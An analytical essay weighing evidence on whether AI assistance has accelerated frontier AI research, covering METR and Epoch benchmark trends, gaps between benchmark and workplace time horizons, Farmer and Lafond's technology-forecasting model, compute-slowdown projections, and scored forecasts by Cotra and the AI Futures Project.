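Progress comes from more compute and from better methods. If only the methods speed up, they have to make up for the compute that does not. When methods normally supply half the growth, they must improve three times as fast to double the total, and when they supply two-thirds, 2.5 times as fast. Cotra takes a range of two to three. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing time for experiments. If labour has weight *w* in that work and the supply of experiment compute is unchanged, then

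speed-up of labour = (speed-up of methods)^(1/*w*).

Cotra treats labour and compute as about equally important, so *w* is one-half and labour must become four to nine times faster. She raises this to about ten times because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times, which is consistent with her figure.

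The agreement is weak evidence, because people are poor judges of how long their work would have taken without help and the result depends heavily on *w*. For methods to improve three times as fast, labour must speed up 9-fold if *w* is 0.5 but 39-fold if it is 0.3. In April, Anthropic's staff reported working about four times as fast with Mythos Preview as with no AI. The company calculated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that speed-up, which is closer to the higher figure. If that calculation was right, a twelvefold speed-up in November would be too small to double progress.

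### Catching up

A company can also speed up because it has adopted something its rivals already had. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist applies this idea to METR's result in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024. On this account, the industry's acceleration in 2024 was OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models showed no similar acceleration until late 2025. If AI research assistants had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the leading company should now be moving about four times as fast as in 2023. Instead, each of these two companies seems to have doubled its speed once. Anthropic's doubling might then have come from large-scale reinforcement learning, which benefited it a year later than OpenAI.

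Epoch's public scores offer a test. The table gives each company's best score on three dates and its rate of progress between those dates. The baseline period is the same as METR's.

| | 1 March 2024 | 1 October 2025 | 13 August 2026 | Points a year before October 2025 | Points a year after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 126.2 | 150.0 | 161.7 | 15.0 | 13.5 |
| Anthropic | 126.5 | 146.9 | 162.5 | 12.9 | 18.0 |

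Anthropic went from three points behind to slightly ahead. Its pace rose about 1.4-fold, or 1.75-fold if the count stops in June, on the day it released Fable 5. OpenAI's pace did not rise. Anthropic's earlier record fits nostalgebraist's account too. Its best models gained about 11 points a year between July 2023 and February 2024, not much less than over the next year and a half.

This explanation has two problems. First, Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, about eight months before its speed-up, so heavy spending on reinforcement learning would have to be what came late, not the method itself. Second, METR saw Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the current speed-up to AI assistance. Both accounts may be partly right, since reinforcement learning could have started the acceleration in late 2025 and AI assistance could have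 kept it going.

Even if the change comes from Anthropic catching up, it may not be harmless or brief. If Anthropic keeps its faster pace after taking the lead, the whole frontier speeds up, as in the example of a newcomer that overtakes an established method. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a similar effect in company revenues. OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the growth rate of their combined revenue rose as Anthropic's share increased, even though neither company's own growth rate did.

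Google's recent progress is a clearer case of catching up. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) scored the model at 53 points on its index of general ability, 23 more than Google's previous model above its cheaper Flash class. This was a huge jump for Google, but it did not raise the highest score on the index, because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra already had 53.

### Minutes at work, hours on the test

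The technology writer Ramez Naam disputes the picture of AI ability that these indexes give. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons inferred from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own research work. At 80 percent success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. For the best public model of September 2026, the benchmarks implied a horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calls that 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies company figures of about 12 and 9 minutes.

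Much of this gap comes from the measures. METR times people who are new to the task, such as freelance contractors, and someone who already knows the project would often need much less time. Its tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR has repeatedly warned that AI does worse on messy work. The 26.7-hour figure is extrapolated from ECI scores and lies well beyond the range in which METR trusted its direct measurements.

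Tasks that nobody could have done also shorten a model's 80 percent horizon. Suppose that a model's 80 percent horizon is a fifth of its 50 percent horizon, as is typical on METR's tasks, and that 15 percent of the requests in a real workplace are impossible as written. To succeed on 80 percent of all requests, the model must complete 94 percent of the possible ones. Under METR's formula, that cuts its 80 percent horizon by another factor of five, even though the model is no worse. Naam discusses impossible tasks among the objections to his case. If 15 percent of tasks were impossible, they would account for a large part of a 33-fold gap but not all of it.

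The result looks less bleak at a lower standard of reliability. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed without help 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs, but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks related to running models. A company can get a lot of use from a system that succeeds half the time if its work is easy to check, but the 12-minute figure is the better guide when checking is difficult.

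More importantly, Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would suggest. At METR's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, it would have slightly more than doubled. Four months at one company is too short to confirm Becker's suspicion that the tests cover an ever narrower part of real work. But if slow growth at work continues for a year or two, differences in how people time tasks will not explain it, and that suspicion will look right.

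METR's own update of 20 November points to the same weakness. Kinniment and colleagues found that ability relevant to AI research was improving rapidly. But Newsroom America reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Low scores at one date do not show slow progress, since judgement might be improving just as fast from a lower starting point. Nobody has yet published a long enough series of judgement tests to tell.

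### Disputes that new models could settle

More data will not settle whether AI's time horizon is 12 minutes or a day, because the two figures measure different things. METR and Naam could agree on every measurement and still chart different numbers. A manager deciding what work to hand over to AI needs the workplace figure, while someone comparing this year's models with last year's needs a test that stays the same.

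The scores of new models should show whether the frontier has sped up a second time. Three possible rates of progress, starting from Fable 5's score of 162.5 in June, lead to different record scores at the beginning of 2027.

| Points a year after June 2026 | Where the rate comes from | Record on 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Epoch's line for reasoning models | 170 |
| 18 | Anthropic's public models since October 2025 | 173 |
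| 29 | Anthropic's internal index | 179 |

Epoch's 90 percent range for that date runs from 166 to 176. A record of 179 would be clear evidence of a second change, if a point on Anthropic's index is about equal to a point on Epoch's. A record of 173 would fit both the old trend and a moderate acceleration, and it might take another year to tell which is right. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon came too late for Epoch's September data, so their scores will be the first test.

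Scores alone cannot show how much of any speed-up comes from AI. Better human ideas, heavier reinforcement learning and AI research assistants could all produce the same curve. Outsiders would need to know what Anthropic's researchers can do with and without AI, and how much experiments limit their progress, to separate these causes. Anthropic has kept this kind of detail private.

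## Does extrapolation work when the causes are accidents?

Outsiders who cannot tell what caused a speed-up can still extrapolate the trend, and the history of other technologies gives some idea of how far to trust the forecast. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) picked past dates and used only data from before them to forecast the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer.

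### Accidents that last

Their model treats the logarithm of a technology's cost, *y*, as a random walk with drift:

*y* this year = *y* last year + *μ* + *n*.

The drift *μ* is the average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall, and *n* is a random shock with standard deviation *K*. Lucky discoveries, shortages and price wars all count as shocks. The forecaster doesn't need to explain the shocks, but has to assume that they average zero and that their typical size stays about the same.

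Shocks in this random walk model are permanent. If a discovery cuts the cost by an extra 20 percent one year, the forecaster extrapolates from the new, lower cost. The usual method fits one straight line through the whole record, which treats the extra cut as a temporary deviation from that line. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially for the near future. Accidents seem to change where a technology ends up, but a forecaster can still extrapolate by updating the starting point after each one.

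Suppose the forecaster estimates the drift from the last *m* yearly changes and looks *τ* years ahead. The expected squared error, in units of *K*², is

(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

The *τ* term comes from future shocks, which accumulate each year. The *τ*²/*m* term comes from getting the drift slightly wrong, which takes the forecast further off every year. The two terms are equal when the forecast extends as far ahead as the record goes back. The fraction in front accounts for *K* also being an estimate, and it matters only for short records. A typical five-year forecast misses by about 2.5 times *K* with 33 years of data, and by 3.6 times *K* with seven years, which is roughly what exists for AI time horizons.

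To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each from only six years of data. Errors grew with time about as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted. Shocks seem to come in runs, with good years tending to follow good years. After they allowed for this by adding one number, the same for every technology, the predicted errors matched the real ones well. They chose that number to get the best match, so the fit is a little less impressive than it looks. Forecasts more than 11 years ahead tended to be slightly too optimistic.

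The choice of technologies also made the test easier. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. They judged this from the full record, including years that their imaginary forecaster could not have seen. The test therefore shows how well trends continue among technologies that did keep improving, but real forecasters don't know in advance which technologies those will be.

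### Seventeen years of solar panels

In 2013 a solar module cost $0.82 per watt of capacity. Its cost had been falling about 10 percent a year (*μ* = −0.10), with *K* at 0.15, and Farmer and Lafond had 33 years of data. With the allowance for runs of good and bad years, their formula gives these forecasts in 2013 dollars.

| Year | Middle forecast | 95 percent range | Top of range ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
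| 2014 | $0.74 | $0.55–$1.01 | 1.8 |
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.19–$1.28 | 6.6 |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.07–$1.29 | 18 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02–$1.18 | 62 |

Even after decades of falling prices, the model gives about a 5 percent chance that solar modules will cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. By 2024 Chinese factories were selling modules for about 10 cents a watt, well below the model's middle forecast of 27 cents for that year but within its forecast range.

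Technologies that improve faster also improve less steadily. The cost of DNA sequencing, which improved fastest in the set, fell by an average of 57 percent a year, but the rate varied so much that a one-year forecast could easily be off by a factor of five. AI time horizons have grown faster than sequencing costs fell, and have so far stayed closer to their trend. But if AI progress is nearly as noisy as sequencing, a one-year forecast that is off by a factor of two or three would not be evidence that the trend has changed.

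### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that *μ* never changes, so it leaves out lasting changes of speed. Farmer and Lafond saw clear examples of such changes in their data. Because they tested the method on real records, their measured errors already include the effect of these changes, which was not large enough to make the forecasts useless. But most of those records cover less than 40 years of one product's history, so they contain nothing like a move between Hanson's growth modes. They also contain no jump like the atomic bomb's, though such jumps are rare.

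The model also predicts cost from the date alone, so its forecasts depend on whatever drove the trend continuing to grow. A rival method, Wright's law, predicts cost from the total number of units ever made. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Wright's law did only slightly better, and that the two methods usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts. One likely reason is that production of most of these technologies was growing roughly exponentially. The two forecasts would differ much more if production growth slowed. Similarly, AI forecasts based on the date would differ more from those based on compute if growth in compute slowed.

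### If compute grows more slowly

The model that Becker built with two colleagues deals with this case. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that a model's time horizon depends on its effective compute, so more training compute and better methods both lengthen it. They also assume that better methods come from experiments, which need compute as well. If ideas get harder to find, methods can keep improving at a steady rate only while the compute for experiments keeps growing. Both sources of progress then depend on compute, and after a short adjustment

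growth rate of time horizon = *c* × growth rate of compute,

where *c* is a constant. If compute growth halves, so does the growth of time horizons.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but hardly in method. Models trained with ten times the compute had time horizons about 2.8 times as long. The slope was similar in both families, though it flattened somewhat among the largest models. The researchers describe this result as consistent with their theory but not decisive.

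They then used OpenAI's own projections, in which the company's compute grows at about the old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. A model with a one-month horizon at 50 percent success would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent success, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones slip further because more of the progress towards them has to happen in the slow period. If doublings take 14 months instead of seven, a milestone four doublings away arrives 28 months late, and one eight doublings away arrives 56 months late.

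These estimated delays depend on leaving out AI researchers. The basic version includes no research labour, so AI cannot speed up its own development by doing research. Adding human researchers makes little difference, since halving compute growth would still cut the growth of horizons by about 45 percent, but adding millions of AI researchers might change the result substantially.

The starting rate also looks out of date. Whitfill and colleagues used the seven-month doubling time from 2019 to 2025. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that METR estimated in its November update that the best models could complete tasks that take people about a work week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, they would reach a work month by the middle of 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. Becker himself now expects remarkable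 milestones to arrive before slower compute growth has much effect.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

In January 2026 Cotra published forecasts for the end of the year on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Claude Opus 4.5 held the record time horizon at the time, at just under five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by December. She raised her forecast to 24 hours because the trend might have sped up, and put the chance of anything above 40 hours at about one in five.

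She abandoned that figure within two months. METR had measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, but the model had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year. The work week that METR reported in November suggests her January forecast was too low and her March one too high, but the comparison is rough because METR had added more open-ended tasks in between.

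Her forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index did better. The top score in January was 154 and rising by 15.5 points a year, and she predicted 169. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the leading model scored 166, about ten weeks of progress short of her forecast. That score is also evidence against a second speed-up among public models as fast as the one on Anthropic's internal index. At a pace of 29 points a year, the record would have reached nearly 168 by mid-August, before GPT-6 Astra came out.

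Cotra extended a line in both cases, using the recent slope for the index and mostly the average slope since 2019 for time horizons. The faster recent slope for time horizons was already public. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had estimated that horizons were doubling every 135 days that year, compared with 210 days historically. Starting from Opus 4.5, his figure gives a horizon of about 38 hours for the end of 2026. The same post also describes an error in the other direction. Greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments that much more reinforcement learning would bring horizons to eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's was about two and a quarter hours.

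Cotra's errors also went in both directions. For 2025 she had overestimated scores on most benchmarks and badly underestimated AI companies' revenue. In August 2026 she scored ten more concrete predictions in Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), and judged that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than she had expected. Progress in mathematics was far ahead of her expectations, but no AI was close to organising a wedding for 100 guests. She noted that she had picked milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

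### The AI Futures Project's revision

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, made a bigger change to its forecast in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than only a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given even odds that this would happen before 2029.

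The revision rests mainly on METR's estimate for Anthropic. If AI caused 80 percent of a doubling in speed, measured on a logarithmic scale, then AI alone accounts for a speed-up of 2^0.8, or about 1.7 times. Lifland and colleagues use that figure. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. They kept the model but discarded every simulated future without such a speed-up. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in the remaining simulations was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

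By the same arithmetic, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times for the whole speed-up implies that AI's part is between 1.2 and 2.4 times. At the low end, AI's part would be no larger than the figure Lifland and colleagues consider for May.

It is also odd to rely on a model's simulations after a result to which the model gave such a low probability. Suppose that METR would report a result like this 60 percent of the time if AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, and 10 percent of the time if it had not. Someone who trusted the model's 4 percent should then raise it to only 20 percent. Lifland and colleagues could answer that the model was wrong, and they discuss several ways in which it might have been, but then its surviving simulations deserve less trust too.

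Some later evidence fits those simulations badly. In a typical simulation, AI matched the research judgement of a median human researcher by September 2026. Ten days after the revision, METR reported that its staff had found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Naam also calculates that the time horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario are more than 110 times as long as those OpenAI and Google report for their own research work. The simpler extrapolations do not depend on the model, so a date in 2027 or 2028 could still be right.

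### Whose errors were larger?

Time horizons allow a rough comparison. The old trend can start from OpenAI's o1, as in an example by Kwa and colleagues, with a horizon of 39 minutes that doubles every 218 days. The S-curve is the single curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to models up to November 2025. In the table, a work week is 40 hours and each error is measured in doublings.

| Forecast | Predicted horizon | Measured horizon | Error |
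|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend from o1 | 6 hours in November 2026 | 40 hours | 2.7 too low |
| S-curve | never above 4.5 hours | 40 hours | at least 3.2 too low |
| Possible leap from reinforcement learning | 8 hours in August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 1.8 too high |
| Cotra in January | 24 hours in December 2026 | 40 hours in November | 0.7 too low |
| Cotra in March | over 100 hours in December 2026 | 40 hours in November | at least 1.3 too high |

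The forecast of a slowdown did worst, but the old trend was not much better. Cotra did best in January, when she started from the old trend and adjusted it slightly towards the recent data. Whitfill and colleagues expect a slowdown only after 2028, so nobody can score their forecast yet.

These five tests are not independent. They all concern one measure over about two years, and the acceleration that began in 2024 explains most of the errors on the low side. If AI had stalled in 2025 instead, the S-curve would have looked very accurate. The measure is also reaching its limit. In April 2026, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) used other benchmark scores to predict a 16-hour horizon for Claude Mythos Preview. That was the most METR's tasks could reliably measure, so the forecast was never properly tested.

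People can sometimes foresee a change in the pace of progress by thinking about its causes. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues wrote that AI would probably do a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours, and that progress would then speed up. METR's estimate for Anthropic came when horizons were about that long. The prediction was too vague to be much evidence of foresight, but extrapolating a straight line would not have produced it.

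A few years of success is also little evidence of how long a trend will last. Suppose one forecaster thinks a trend has a 2 percent chance of breaking each year, and another thinks 15 percent. If the trend then holds for five years, as METR's did before 2024, the evidence favours the first forecaster by only two to one. Reaching twenty to one would take 21 unbroken years. An unbroken record also provides no information about the new rate after a break. Farmer and Lafond could estimate the usual size of errors from 53 technologies, but Hanson had only two examples from which to estimate the size of a change between growth modes.
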